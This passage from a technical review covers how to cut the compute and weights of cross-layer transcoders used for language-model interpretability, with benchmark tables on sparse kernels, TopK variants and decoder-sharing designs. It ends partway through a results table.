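JumpReLU, the activation function in Anthropic's CLTs, makes it harder to skip the zeros during training. It leaves a feature's response unchanged above a learned threshold and sets it to zero below. On almost every token, a tiny change in the threshold makes no difference to the loss, so the ordinary gradient can't train it. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, got round this with a straight-through estimator, which supplies an approximate gradient whenever the response falls inside a window around the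 threshold. Inside the window, the gradient for the threshold $\theta_i$ of feature $i$ is proportional to

$$2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) - \lambda$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder column, $x - \hat{x}$ is the remaining error and $\lambda$ is the penalty for one more active feature. The first term estimates how much the feature would reduce the error if it were active. If that is more than $\lambda$, training lowers the threshold. The calculation needs the decoder column even when the feature is just below the threshold and therefore inactive, and in a CLT it needs the columns for every later layer as well.

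The effect depends on the width of the window. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 0.001, while Anthropic's January 2025 recipe uses 2, which is much wider even after allowing for the different scaling of the data. Early in training, a window that wide could contain a large share of the features. Anthropic's recipe also lets the approximate gradient reach all the weights, not just the thresholds, and adds a small penalty on inactive features to stop them from dying out. That penalty gives the encoder a gradient for every inactive feature, but it doesn't force the decoder to process zeros, because it depends on the length of a feature's decoder columns and not on the error.

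Ameisen and colleagues thought it plausible that the gradients on inactive features don't matter, or that another activation function would work as well, but they hadn't tested either idea. Draye and colleagues later trained with JumpReLU, using dense arithmetic until few enough features were active and then switching to sparse decoding. TopK avoids the need for gradients on inactive features because it keeps a fixed number of the strongest responses, and its main loss gives no gradient to the rest.

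### Dividing the decoder by output dimension

If each GPU holds the complete decoder columns of its own features, the GPUs need a dense all-reduce to add up their predictions. Ameisen and colleagues suggested avoiding this all-reduce by keeping the encoder divided by feature but giving each GPU a slice of every feature's decoder columns. With 128 GPUs and a residual stream of width 4,096, a slice is 32 numbers from each column. Each GPU can then predict its own 32 dimensions of every MLP output and calculate the error on them without the other GPUs' predictions. The GPUs still have to share which features are active and, on the backward pass, send the gradients for those features back to the encoder.

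For a batch of 8,192 tokens, the dense all-reduce sums arrays of 1.2 billion numbers. The same batch has 2.9 million active features. Zhuo and colleagues represent each one with four numbers (its activation, token, layer and position in the dictionary), for a total of 11.8 million, about a hundredth as many as in the dense arrays.

Choosing the features can take more communication than exchanging them. To find the 360 highest scores for a token, Zhuo and colleagues have each GPU send its own 360 highest. If all 128 GPUs share one dictionary, they send 377 million scores per batch, 32 times as many numbers as exchanging the active features requires. This may be one reason communication time fell by only two thirds. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a version with less communication, in which each GPU sends at most about twice its average share of the final selection.

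The August 2025 joint report by Lindsey and colleagues describes a Google DeepMind version in which each GPU selects an equal share of the active features from its own part of the dictionary, so the GPUs don't need to compare scores at all. The drawback is that a strong feature on one GPU can no longer displace a weaker one on another. The researchers weren't sure whether this harmed their CLTs enough to outweigh the gain in speed.

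The same report includes a small test of EleutherAI's implementation on four A40 GPUs in one machine, with about 524,000 features and 64 active per token. It reached 47.8 per cent of the theoretical speed with the decoder split between the GPUs by output dimension, and 40 per cent with it split by feature. Replacing TopK with another selection rule, Groupmax, raised the figure to 65.3 per cent. TopK selection must therefore have taken at least a quarter of the time. With a dense CLT decoder, the time spent on selection would hardly have been noticeable.

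Replacing the all-reduce with an exchange of feature activations saves bandwidth only if the activations are sparse. A 36-layer CLT with 32,768 features per layer has eight times as many activations as predicted outputs, so exchanging all of them would take more bandwidth than the all-reduce.

### Why memory bandwidth limits sparse kernels

Lindsey and colleagues also timed several sparse kernels on one large decoding task with about a million tokens, 128 active features per token, 524,288 total features and decoder columns of 2,048 numbers.

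| Implementation | Forward pass (seconds) | Backward pass (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch sparse multiplication, COO format | 8.35 | not given |
| PyTorch embedding_bag | 1.87 | not given |
| PyTorch sparse multiplication, CSR format | 0.87 | 1.96 |
| OpenAI kernel | 0.84 | 3.62 |
| Meta's xformers kernel | 0.84 | 1.81 |

COO and CSR are two formats for storing a mostly empty matrix, and here the choice between them changes the forward time almost tenfold. The three fastest implementations take nearly the same time because memory bandwidth limits them all. For every active feature on every token, the GPU fetches a decoder column from memory and does only one multiplication and one addition with each number in it. The kernels reached about 95 per cent of the maximum speed that Lindsey and colleagues estimated from memory bandwidth alone.

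The task requires 134 million column fetches, or about 550 GB in 16-bit numbers. An A40 reads roughly 700 GB per second, so the fetches would take 0.79 seconds. The timings fit that GPU well, although the researchers may have used a different one. At half its peak speed, the A40 would finish the arithmetic in about 0.007 seconds. A dense multiplication has 4,096 times as many FLOPs but would take only 36 times as long as the best sparse kernels, or about 30 seconds, because it can fetch a column once and use it for many tokens. Sparse kernels can't do this easily, since different tokens activate different features.

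*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a similar gap between theory and practice for a transcoder design in which a matrix multiplication needs only a limited number of rows. In principle, its throughput could be about 160 times that of a dense encoder, but memory bandwidth again limited the actual speed-up to about 2 times.

CLTs also need more memory bandwidth than PLTs, a disadvantage that barely shows up in FLOP counts. If active features are spread evenly over the layers, sparse decoding in a 36-layer CLT fetches an average of 18.5 decoder columns per active feature, compared with one in a PLT. With equal numbers of active features, the CLT therefore moves 18.5 times as much decoder data.

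### Cross-Layer TopK

Sparse decoding is simplest when every token has the same number of active features, because the arrays then have a fixed size. Ordinary TopK guarantees this by choosing, say, 10 features in each of 36 layers. But some layers are much harder to predict than others. In a CLT trained this way on Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues found that unexplained variance was about 5 to 12 per cent in the first few layers and over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19.

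An alternative, Cross-Layer TopK, pools the features of all 36 layers and keeps the 360 with the highest scores for each token. A feature's score is its activation times the combined length of all its decoder columns, which measures the total size of what it would write. The number of active features per token stays fixed, but training can shift them towards the layers where they reduce the error most.

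Zhuo and colleagues compared it with three other methods, using 32,768 features per layer for every method. They counted a feature as dead if it had not been active in the last 8.2 million tokens.

| Method | Active features per token, all layers | Unexplained variance | Dead features | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| Per-layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
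| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, after training | 289 | 29.04% | not given | 0.578 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 |

The improvement over per-layer TopK is real but small. Zhuo and colleagues' scaling rules imply that per-layer TopK would need about 17 per cent more active features, or a dictionary about 14 per cent larger, to reduce error by a similar amount. Unexplained variance fell in 27 of the 36 layers, with drops of 1.3 to 1.6 points in layers 15 to 19. The last nine layers, which lost most of their active features, did not improve, and in the worst of them unexplained variance rose by 2.2 points. Someone studying how a model selects its output word might therefore prefer per-layer TopK.

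JumpReLU did much worse, and its dead features probably explain a good part of the gap. If 41 per cent of a dictionary's features are dead, the scaling rule for dictionary size predicts that unexplained variance will rise from 27.1 to about 29.5 per cent. The rest of the gap may partly reflect tuning, since Zhuo and colleagues found the method sensitive to the strength of their penalty. The penalty was meant to bring JumpReLU down to 360 active features, but it weakened as the number approached the target, and training stalled at 452. The comparison on Qwen3-8B shows that TopK is easier to get right when each training run is expensive, but not that it is better in general. Lindsey and colleagues, who used a different penalty, got their best GPT-2 results with JumpReLU.

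BatchTopK shares one budget across all the tokens in a batch as well as all the layers. Its error during training was 26.98 per cent, slightly lower than Cross-Layer TopK's. But a dictionary in use may have to process one prompt at a time, so researchers estimate a fixed threshold for each feature after training. Those thresholds were too high, especially for rare features, and left only 289 features active per token.

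### 56 times less arithmetic, 2.9 times less time

Zhuo and colleagues give formulas for the FLOPs in a training step. Per token, and in the notation used for the other dictionaries, they are

$$C_{\text{dense}} = 2Lmn\,(3L+5), \qquad C_{\text{sparse}} = 2n\,\big(2Lm + 3K(L+1)\big)$$

where K is the number of active features per token, summed over layers. The term 2Lm covers the encoder's forward pass and gradient. The term 3K(L + 1) covers the decoder, which runs twice because of the auxiliary loss. For Qwen3-8B, L = 36, m = 32,768, n = 4,096 and K = 360.

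| FLOPs per token (billions) | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Decoder | 1,072.7 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1,092.0 | 19.7 |

The total falls 56-fold, and the encoder accounts for 98 per cent of what remains. The reduction is close to the 57-fold figure calculated earlier only because two differences cancel out. The auxiliary loss nearly doubles the dense total, and Zhuo and colleagues' dense encoder gradient doubles the sparse total. If they also skipped inactive features in that gradient, about 10 billion FLOPs would remain.

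Zhuo and colleagues start training with 3,600 active features per token and gradually reduce the number to 360. Even with 3,600 active features in both passes, the decoder would take only 3.3 billion FLOPs, a seventh of the total. Further savings in arithmetic therefore have to come mostly from the encoder, although *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that most earlier work on efficiency had focused on the decoder. Recording the model's activity, at about 16 billion FLOPs per token, now takes almost as much arithmetic as training the CLT.

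Zhuo and colleagues timed four versions of the training step on 128 GPUs, with 8,192 tokens per step.

| Version | Arithmetic and memory access (seconds) | Communication (seconds) | Whole step (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder divided by feature, dense | 0.800 | 0.224 | 1.025 | 1.0 |
| Decoder divided by output dimension, dense | 0.451 | 0.101 | 0.552 | 1.9 |
| The same, fetching active columns only | 0.334 | 0.102 | 0.436 | 2.4 |
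| The same, with a fused kernel | 0.281 | 0.074 | 0.355 | 2.9 |

The second version does as much arithmetic as the first but moves less data, and it accounts for 0.473 of the 0.670 seconds saved. In the first version, every GPU keeps running totals for all 4,096 output dimensions and updates them for each pair of layers, which creates memory traffic of about 45 billion numbers each time the decoder runs. The second version divides the output dimensions among the GPUs, which divides that traffic too. It loses part of the gain because it expands the list of active features into a large array of mostly zeros before multiplying. The third version avoids the array but stores a temporary copy of every column it fetches. The fused kernel avoids both by fetching, scaling and adding in one operation.

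Arithmetic took at most 0.451 seconds of the original step, so removing all of it and changing nothing else would have made the step at most 1.8 times faster. In the final version, the remaining arithmetic would take about 0.003 seconds on H100s at half their peak speed. Nearly all of the 0.281 seconds must go to memory access, selecting features and other overheads, but Zhuo and colleagues don't time these separately. Better software might reduce them considerably.

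A 2.9-fold speed-up is still useful. It cuts the time to train on 3.2 billion tokens from 4.6 days to 1.6, and the GPU hours from about 14,000 to 4,900. At $3 per GPU hour, that saves roughly $28,000 per run.

With sparse decoding, the GPUs still have to store all 94.2 billion of the CLT's weights, because a feature that is inactive on one token may be active on the next. Each update covers 32,768 tokens, so the average feature is active about ten times per update, and most decoder columns will need a new gradient. At 12 bytes per weight, the weights, gradients and optimiser states therefore still need at least 15 H100s.

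Dividing the decoder this way saves some working memory. On eight GPUs, each GPU still needs all the inputs but only an eighth of the targets and predictions, so together these arrays shrink from 7.2 GB to 3.0 GB per GPU. With 8-bit optimiser states, the Qwen3-8B CLT would then in theory fit on a single machine with eight H100s, whereas it slightly exceeds the available memory when the decoder is divided by feature.

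## Can the decoder be shrunk by sharing, factorising or removing weights?

Sparse decoding removes most of a CLT's arithmetic but none of its weights, and 89.4 billion of the 94.2 billion weights in the Qwen3-8B CLT are in the decoder. In their joint report of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues suspect that many decoder weights are redundant. If so, it should be possible to delete some of them, share them across features or layers, or replace them with products of smaller matrices. Several such designs would shrink the Qwen3-8B CLT to little more than the 9.7 billion weights of a PLT set. However, the published tests are few and mostly on small models, and none shows a dictionary matching a full CLT with far fewer weights.

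### Limiting how far a feature writes

The simplest change is to let each feature write to only K layers, its home layer and the K − 1 after it:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=\max(1,\,\ell-K+1)}^{\ell} D^{k \to \ell}\, a^k + c^\ell$$

This leaves KL − K(K − 1)/2 decoder matrices. With K = 1 the dictionary is a PLT set, and with K = L it is a full CLT.

| Window K | Decoder matrices | All weights for Qwen3-8B (billions) | Share of the full CLT |
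|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 9.7 | 10% |
| 2 | 71 | 14.4 | 15% |
| 4 | 138 | 23.4 | 25% |
| 8 | 260 | 39.7 | 42% |
| 18 | 495 | 71.3 | 76% |
| 36 | 666 | 94.2 | 100% |

The evidence on limiting features to a window of layers comes from crosscoders. In their 2024 note, Lindsey and colleagues tried "convolutional" crosscoders, in which each feature reads from and writes to K neighbouring layers. With F features and a model of width n, such a crosscoder has 2KFn weights. For 1.18 million features on Qwen3-8B, a crosscoder with a four-layer window would have 38.7 billion weights, compared with 347.9 billion for one that spans all the layers.

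The loss fell roughly in a straight line as the window grew from one layer (K = 1) to the full depth of the model (K = 18). They had hoped it would drop steeply and then level off, so that a short window would keep most of the benefit for a fraction of the compute. With a straight line, a window of six layers takes six times the compute of per-layer SAEs but gets only 29 per cent of the improvement that the full window gives. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same compute, so shortening the window was no better than using fewer features.

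Limiting each feature to a window of layers might do less harm in a CLT than in a crosscoder. The crosscoders had to reconstruct the residual stream, so a concept that persists for 18 layers needed decoder columns at all 18. With a window of four, the dictionary had to learn the concept again every four layers. A CLT has to predict only what the MLP blocks add, so if later blocks add nothing to a concept, its feature needs no columns there. The 2025 joint report lists restricted ranges for CLTs as an open question, and there seems to be no published test.

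Another option is to divide the layers into blocks and train a separate CLT on each. Six six-layer CLTs for Qwen3-8B would have 21.7 billion weights in total. At 12 bytes per weight, each would need about 43 GB for its weights, gradients and optimiser states, so a researcher could train them one after another on a single H100. But no feature could span two blocks. The two-layer CLT for a chess model in *Chessformer* is in effect one such block. Its reconstruction error was 1.6 per cent, but that is little evidence of how well longer blocks would work on a language model.

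In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues also suggest giving cross-layer decoders to a random subset of features, or only to features in certain layers. If a tenth of the features in each layer of the Qwen3-8B CLT could write to every later layer and the rest only to their own, the dictionary would have 18.1 billion weights. This would suit a model in which some concepts persist across layers and most don't, since training could sort the concepts into the two groups of features. The savings from choosing by layer depend on which layers are chosen. The CLT would have 30.2 billion weights if only features in the last 18 layers could write to every later layer, but 73.7 billion if only those in the first 18 could. The report gives no results for either idea.

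Restricting the range would also block the longest shortcuts that worry critics of CLTs, but it wouldn't block short ones like the one in their toy network, which ran only from the first layer to the second.

### How much do existing CLTs write to later layers?

If trained CLTs put little weight on later layers, removing those columns would do little damage. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured this on the two open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. For a feature $i$ with home layer $k$ and decoder columns $d_i^{k \to \ell}$, the cross-layer decoder ratio is

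$$\text{CLDR}_i = \frac{\sum_{\ell > k} \|d_i^{k \to \ell}\|^2}{\sum_{\ell \ge k} \|d_i^{k \to \ell}\|^2}$$

A ratio of 0 means the feature writes only to its home layer. Most features had a ratio above 0.8, so keeping only the home-layer columns would discard most of what the decoder has learned.

The ratio doesn't measure how far ahead a feature writes, which matters when choosing a window. A feature could score 0.8 by writing mostly to the next layer or by spreading its weight over twenty. High values also come partly from the number of columns. A feature in layer 13 of the Gemma CLT has 14 columns, and if they were all the same length, its ratio would be 0.93. A ratio of 0.8 would mean that its home layer gets nearly three times an equal share. Column lengths are also an imperfect guide to importance, as the gap between decoder weights and actual dependence in standard crosscoders shows.

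One group of features in late layers had lower ratios, around 0.5, and encoder rows that closely match single neurons in the model's own MLP block. In every layer examined, the more closely a feature matched a neuron, the less it wrote to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections don't reflect the model's real computation. They base this on separate tests of per-layer transcoders, in which neuron-like features accounted for nearly all of the agreement with how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. But a feature that merges several layers' work has no reason to resemble one neuron, so a successful CLT would also produce this correlation.

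Trimming the neuron-like features would save little, because they are concentrated in late layers, where each feature has few decoder columns. In the Qwen3-8B CLT, removing every cross-layer column from features in the last 12 layers would shrink the decoder by 10 per cent.

### Feature directions change from layer to layer

Whether weights can be shared depends on how similar a feature's decoder columns are across layers. In the 2024 crosscoder, Lindsey and colleagues found that most features' directions were far more similar across layers than chance would predict, but drifted substantially even where the feature remained strong. Some features kept a fairly stable direction for as long as they had appreciable weight, while others turned about as fast as they faded. One lasted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly.

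A related experiment by Lindsey and colleagues suggests a cause. They trained a crosscoder that read the residual stream activity before one MLP block and reconstructed both that activity and the block's output. Some features were present in both places, but their two directions were only weakly related on average. The researchers suggest that MLP blocks pass many features along without any nonlinear change, but write them in a different direction.

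These crosscoders described the residual stream, while a CLT's decoder columns describe what each MLP block adds to it. But if every block wrote a concept along the concept's existing direction, the concept would grow stronger without changing direction. So where MLP blocks cause the drift, the feature's CLT columns can't all be parallel. Attention blocks may cause some of the drift too, and a CLT doesn't have to model that part.

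### Incremental CLTs

An incremental CLT keeps one decoder per target layer and makes the features of all earlier layers share it. At each layer, the joint report's pseudocode runs that layer's encoder and appends the activations to a running list. It then passes every set of activations in the list through the current layer's decoder and sums the results. A standard CLT follows the same steps but has a different decoder for each entry in the list.

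Because the decoder is linear, the program can add the activations first and decode the total once:

$$s^\ell = s^{\ell-1} + a^\ell, \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = D^\ell s^\ell + c^\ell$$

Here $s^\ell$ is a running total of length m, starting from zero. There are L encoders and L decoders, so an incremental CLT for Qwen3-8B with 32,768 features per layer has 9.7 billion weights, the same as the PLT set, and takes the same number of FLOPs. It needs more memory for activations than PLTs do, because the error at a late layer depends on activations from all the earlier ones. Training therefore can't free one layer's memory before starting the next.

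The sharing requires feature 500 in layer 3 and feature 500 in layer 7, for example, to write in exactly the same direction at layer 10. Training therefore has to give features with the same meaning the same number in each layer, or the features will interfere. The directions can still differ freely from one target layer to the next, so the method can follow drift across layers.

On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that incremental CLTs did about as well as PLTs with a similar number of parameters. Adding a skip connection, a linear path from each MLP block's input to its predicted output, made them comparable to standard CLTs. The researchers were still investigating why.

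This saving is smaller than it sounds, because the researchers used the weights they had saved to add features. Their incremental CLTs had 98,304 features per layer, three times as many as the standard CLTs. By the formulas, they had about 80 per cent as many weights as the standard CLTs and about 75 per cent as many as the PLTs. An incremental CLT with 32,768 features per layer would have had 27 per cent as many weights as the standard one, but the comparison doesn't show how well it would have performed. The reduction in FLOPs also matters less for anyone who already uses sparse decoding, which reduces a standard CLT's FLOPs to nearly the same level.

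### One decoder vector per feature

The same team tried sharing in the other direction, with each feature keeping a single decoder vector for all the layers it writes to. To make this work well, they had to add learned scales and offsets for each target layer:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} D^k \left( u^{\ell} \odot a^k + v^{\ell} \right) + c^\ell$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and the offset $v^\ell$ applies only to active features. For Qwen3-8B this again comes to 9.7 billion weights. The scales and offsets would add at most 44 million more, even if every feature had its own pair for every layer it writes to.

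Unlike an incremental CLT, the method doesn't reduce dense FLOPs, because each feature has a different scale at each target layer and the program has to decode every earlier layer's features again for each target. Without scales, the prediction for layer 20 would be the prediction for layer 19 plus what layer 20's features write.

This variant did no better than incremental CLTs on reconstruction error or replacement score. Drift is a plausible reason, since scales can change the length of a feature's contribution but not its direction.

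### Linear maps common to all features

Ameisen and colleagues suggest a kind of sharing that does allow turning. Each feature would have one decoder vector for its home layer, and a matrix common to all features would convert it into the right vector for each later layer:

$$D^{k \to \ell} = T^{k \to \ell} D^k$$

They think such maps might capture most of the benefit of a CLT, but they report no test. The idea fits the finding that MLP blocks seem to map many features linearly to new directions.

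Each map has n² weights, or 16.8 million for Qwen3-8B. With a separate map for each of the 630 pairs of different layers, the maps have 10.6 billion weights and the whole dictionary has 20.2 billion. A cheaper version would have maps only between neighbouring layers and apply them in sequence:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = T^{\ell-1 \to \ell}\, \hat{y}^{\ell-1} + D^\ell a^\ell$$

This needs only 35 maps, for a total of 10.3 billion weights, about a ninth of the full CLT.

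The two versions also differ in compute. The maps are dense, so sparse decoding can't skip any part of them. Training 630 maps would take about 63 billion FLOPs per token, more than six times as much as the whole CLT takes with sparse decoding. The 35 neighbouring maps would take 3.5 billion.

A shared map is much less flexible than separate columns. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, training can freely choose one matrix's outputs for at most 4,096 independent vectors. Those choices determine the outputs for the other 28,672 features in the layer, because their vectors are combinations of the first 4,096. If two features have similar directions at their home layer, the map will usually give them similar outputs, even if the model amplifies one and drops the other. Giving each feature its own scale would help with amplification but not with direction.

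*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest published test. It trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream of every layer, treating each layer's activity as a separate example. All layers share one encoder and decoder, so the dictionary has 2Fn weights, or 0.27 billion for 32,768 features on Qwen3-8B. Sharing them saves memory but not compute, because training takes about as long as training a separate SAE of the same size for each layer.

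Lawson and colleagues then added a linear map for each layer, taken from the tuned lens. This method translates each layer's activations into the form used at the final layer. Lawson and colleagues applied the map before the encoder and reversed it after the decoder. For Qwen3-8B, 36 such maps would add 0.6 billion weights.

| Model | Unexplained variance, no maps | With maps | Added prediction loss, no maps | With maps |
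|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.097 | 0.030 | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.432 | −0.080 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.414 | 0.827 |

The prediction-loss columns show how much the model's own loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activity. The maps reduced unexplained variance in all three models. However, Lawson and colleagues measured it after applying the maps, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. The added loss fell in the two smaller models but doubled in the largest.

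The maps also didn't clearly increase the number of layers at which a feature was active. For a single token, most features were active at only one layer, with or without maps. If a common rotation were the main reason the SAE used different features for the same concept at different layers, the maps should have made features active at more layers. This is only weak evidence against the proposal for CLTs, because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, not to align features, and the maps in a CLT would be trained together with the dictionary.

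### Skip PLTs as an "effective CLT"

A skip PLT adds a linear path to an ordinary per-layer transcoder:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = D^\ell a^\ell + S^\ell x^\ell + c^\ell$$

The matrix $S^\ell$ has n² weights and no sparsity penalty. For Qwen3-8B, the 36 of them bring the total to 10.3 billion.

As Lindsey and colleagues explain, this gives each feature decoders in later layers without storing them. A feature in layer $k$ adds its decoder vector $d$ to the residual stream. The skip path of the next layer reads that vector and writes a transformed copy, and later layers do the same. Leaving out attention and normalisation, the feature's effective decoder at layer $\ell$ is

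$$S^\ell\, (I + S^{\ell-1}) \cdots (I + S^{k+1})\, d$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for the residual stream carrying the vector forward unchanged. These are linear maps common to all features, much like those that Ameisen and colleagues propose.

On GPT-2, skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same sparsity, but their replacement scores were generally worse except when very few features were active. On Llama 3.2 1B, they did better overall than ordinary PLTs, but by a smaller margin than CLTs did. In both models, a skip PLT had a lower replacement score than an ordinary PLT with the same reconstruction error.

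Lindsey and colleagues believe that skip connections pass on errors from earlier layers. Suppose the dictionary at layer 5 misses part of what the MLP block adds. The missing part is still in the real residual stream, so the skip path at layer 6 reads it, which lowers that layer's reconstruction error. In an attribution graph, however, this influence starts at an error node, so it doesn't count towards the replacement score.

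The shared maps that Ameisen and colleagues suggest wouldn't have this problem, because they would act on what the features write and not on the residual stream. The poor GPT-2 results for skip PLTs therefore don't rule out shared maps. Those results do count against the explanation that CLTs work because their cross-layer decoders mainly imitate the linear part of each MLP block. Lindsey and colleagues ask why, if that were true, skip transcoders don't do as well as CLTs in attribution graphs.

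### Sharing the encoder, routing and linking features

Some designs share encoder weights or omit cross-layer decoders. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) includes a baseline called Shared Encoder, which has one encoder for all layers and a separate decoder for each. On Qwen3-8B it would have 5.0 billion weights, about half as many as a set of per-layer transcoders.

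Shared Encoder came last on most of the paper's measures. One of these, the top-5 ratio, is the share of a feature's total connection strength to the next layer that comes from its five strongest connections. On GPT-2 Large, Shared Encoder scored 0.207, compared with 0.231 for separate SAEs, 0.344 for a CLT and 0.374 for a crosscoder. It also distorted the model's output most and was the least effective for steering. A shared encoder has to recognise a concept by the same direction at every layer, so drift in that direction between layers would probably hurt it.

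Kaneko and colleagues propose S2S, a method for training separate dictionaries so that their features line up. They train each layer's features to predict which features will be active in the next layer, working backwards from the output. S2S needs one encoder and one decoder per layer, or 9.7 billion weights for Qwen3-8B, and takes about 1.5 times as long to train as SAEs. Its top-5 ratio on GPT-2 Large was 0.545. When the researchers used features to steer sentiment or truthfulness in eight models, S2S had the largest effect for a given change in the output distribution in 15 of 16 cases.

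The top-5 ratio is high partly because S2S was trained for exactly that property, as Kaneko and colleagues point out. The steering results are better evidence, but they don't show whether S2S can replace a CLT for circuit tracing. A concept that persists for four layers still has four features, as in the researchers' example of a feature for positive evaluations that they followed from layer 14 to layer 17. A graph would show all those steps, though a reader would know that they belong together. If CLTs do skip real steps, showing them could be an advantage.

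*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) uses a small router to select activity from several layers and pass it to one shared SAE. On Qwen3-8B, a dictionary of 32,768 features would have 0.27 billion weights, and the router would add a negligible number. However, the researchers say their method isn't yet optimised for finding cross-layer features, and the layers the router selects most change with the size and sparsity of the dictionary.

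### Low-rank decoders for individual features

A feature that writes to t layers has t decoder columns of length n. Stacked as rows, they form a t × n matrix. If the rows are all combinations of r directions, the matrix has rank r and can be written as a product:

$$M_i = A_i B_i$$

The r rows of $B_i$ are the directions, and the t × r matrix $A_i$ gives how much of each direction the feature writes at each layer. Together they have r(t + n) numbers instead of tn. For a layer 1 feature in Qwen3-8B, t is 36, so the full matrix has 147,456 numbers, while a rank 1 factorisation has 4,132 and a rank 2 factorisation has 8,264.

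Over the whole dictionary, limiting each feature's decoder to rank r takes almost exactly as many weights as limiting it to a window of r layers, provided that features with r or fewer columns keep them all. The Qwen3-8B CLT would have 9.7 billion weights at rank 1, 14.4 billion at rank 2, 23.4 billion at rank 4 and 39.9 billion at rank 8. For the same memory, a designer can let a feature write freely to four neighbouring layers, or write to every later layer using only four directions.

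Rank 1 is essentially the design with one decoder vector per feature, which Lindsey and colleagues tested without much success. There seems to be no published test of rank 2 or above. Rank 2 would let a feature's direction turn within a plane, which is enough to go gradually from one direction to another. A low rank might also suit features that fade as they turn, since they write least at the layers where their direction has changed most. A feature that stays strong while its direction keeps changing would need a higher rank.

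Existing dictionaries could help settle this without new training. Zhuo and colleagues have published the weights of their Qwen3-8B CLT, so a researcher could calculate how well r directions reproduce each feature's decoder columns. A close match would show that the decoder can be compressed after training, which would make the CLT easier to distribute and use. To save memory during training, the decoder would have to be low-rank from the start. That might work even if compressing a finished CLT didn't, because the features could adapt to the limit as they were learned.

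A low rank would also relieve the bottleneck in sparse decoding. At rank 2, the program would fetch about two vectors and a few coefficients for each active feature, instead of an average of 18.5 decoder columns. At 12 bytes per weight, the dictionary's training state would fall from 1,131 GB to 173 GB, which would fit on three H100s before counting activations.

### fmxcoders

The most developed work on factorisation is *fmxcoders*, in which Demou and colleagues factorise the weights of an acausal crosscoder and train it with some layers hidden. Their main aim is better features. Saving weights is a secondary aim, and their main experiments don't save any.

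They stack the encoder matrices of all layers into a three-dimensional array and do the same for the decoders. Each array has one axis for the n dimensions of the residual stream, one for the F features and one for the L layers. The simpler of their two factorisations, called CP, writes an entry as

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} W_{jr}\, U_{ir}\, V_{\ell r}$$

Each of the R terms combines a direction in the residual stream ($W$) with a pattern over layers ($V$), and $U_{ir}$ sets how much feature $i$ uses combination $r$. All features share the same R combinations, so the number of weights in each array falls from nFL to R(n + F + L).

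The other factorisation, the tensor ring, gives each dimension, feature and layer its own small matrix. It multiplies the three matrices for an entry and adds up the diagonal of the product:

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}\big(G^{(1)}_j\, G^{(2)}_i\, G^{(3)}_\ell\big)$$

The matrices have sizes $R_1 \times R_2$, $R_2 \times R_3$ and $R_3 \times R_1$, so each array has $R_1R_2n + R_2R_3F + R_3R_1L$ weights. The effect of a layer's pattern can depend on which feature uses it, unlike in CP.

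Demou and colleagues trained these crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models, with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. They chose the ranks so that each factorised version had as many weights as a standard crosscoder. At that size, factorisation provides little compression. For Pythia-410M, a CP feature has 7,707 coefficients, compared with 8,192 encoder weights (eight layers of 1,024 each) for a feature in a standard crosscoder.

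#### Hiding layers during training

Training sets each layer's input to zero with a small probability p, separately for each token, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct every layer. A feature that depends on one layer fails whenever that layer's input is zeroed, so training favours features that can use several layers.

To see whether this worked, the researchers measured how much a feature's activation $z_i$ changes when they remove one layer from the input:

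$$S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}\left| \frac{z_i(x) - z_i(x \text{ without layer } \ell)}{z_i(x) + \epsilon} \right|, \qquad c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The score $c_i$, called functional coherence, is 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. Replacing $S_i^\ell$ with the length of the decoder column gives norm coherence, which measures only how evenly the weights are spread across the layers.

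On Pythia-410M, standard crosscoders had a norm coherence above 7 but a functional coherence of only about 2. Neither factorisation alone nor hiding layers in a standard crosscoder changed this. Combining the two, with p = 0.05, roughly doubled functional coherence. Demou and colleagues suggest that hiding layers rewards features that span layers, while factorisation links the weights of different layers so that training can extend a feature from one layer to another.

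In a version trained on Gemma 2 2B, features with high scores often corresponded to concepts. One active on US states and cities scored 6.9, while a digit detector scored 1.0. Using GPT-4o-mini as a judge, the researchers counted 3,319 features with a coherent meaning in that dictionary, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder. They caution that such judges aren't always reliable at telling a shared meaning from a shared grammatical role.

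#### Results with equal weights

The table compares per-layer SAEs, standard crosscoders and tensor-ring fmxcoders. Probing F1 measures how well the single best feature identifies a category, such as the language or topic of a text, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Model | Squared error: SAE | Crosscoder | fmxcoder, p = 0 | Probing F1: SAE | Crosscoder | fmxcoder, p = 0 | fmxcoder, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
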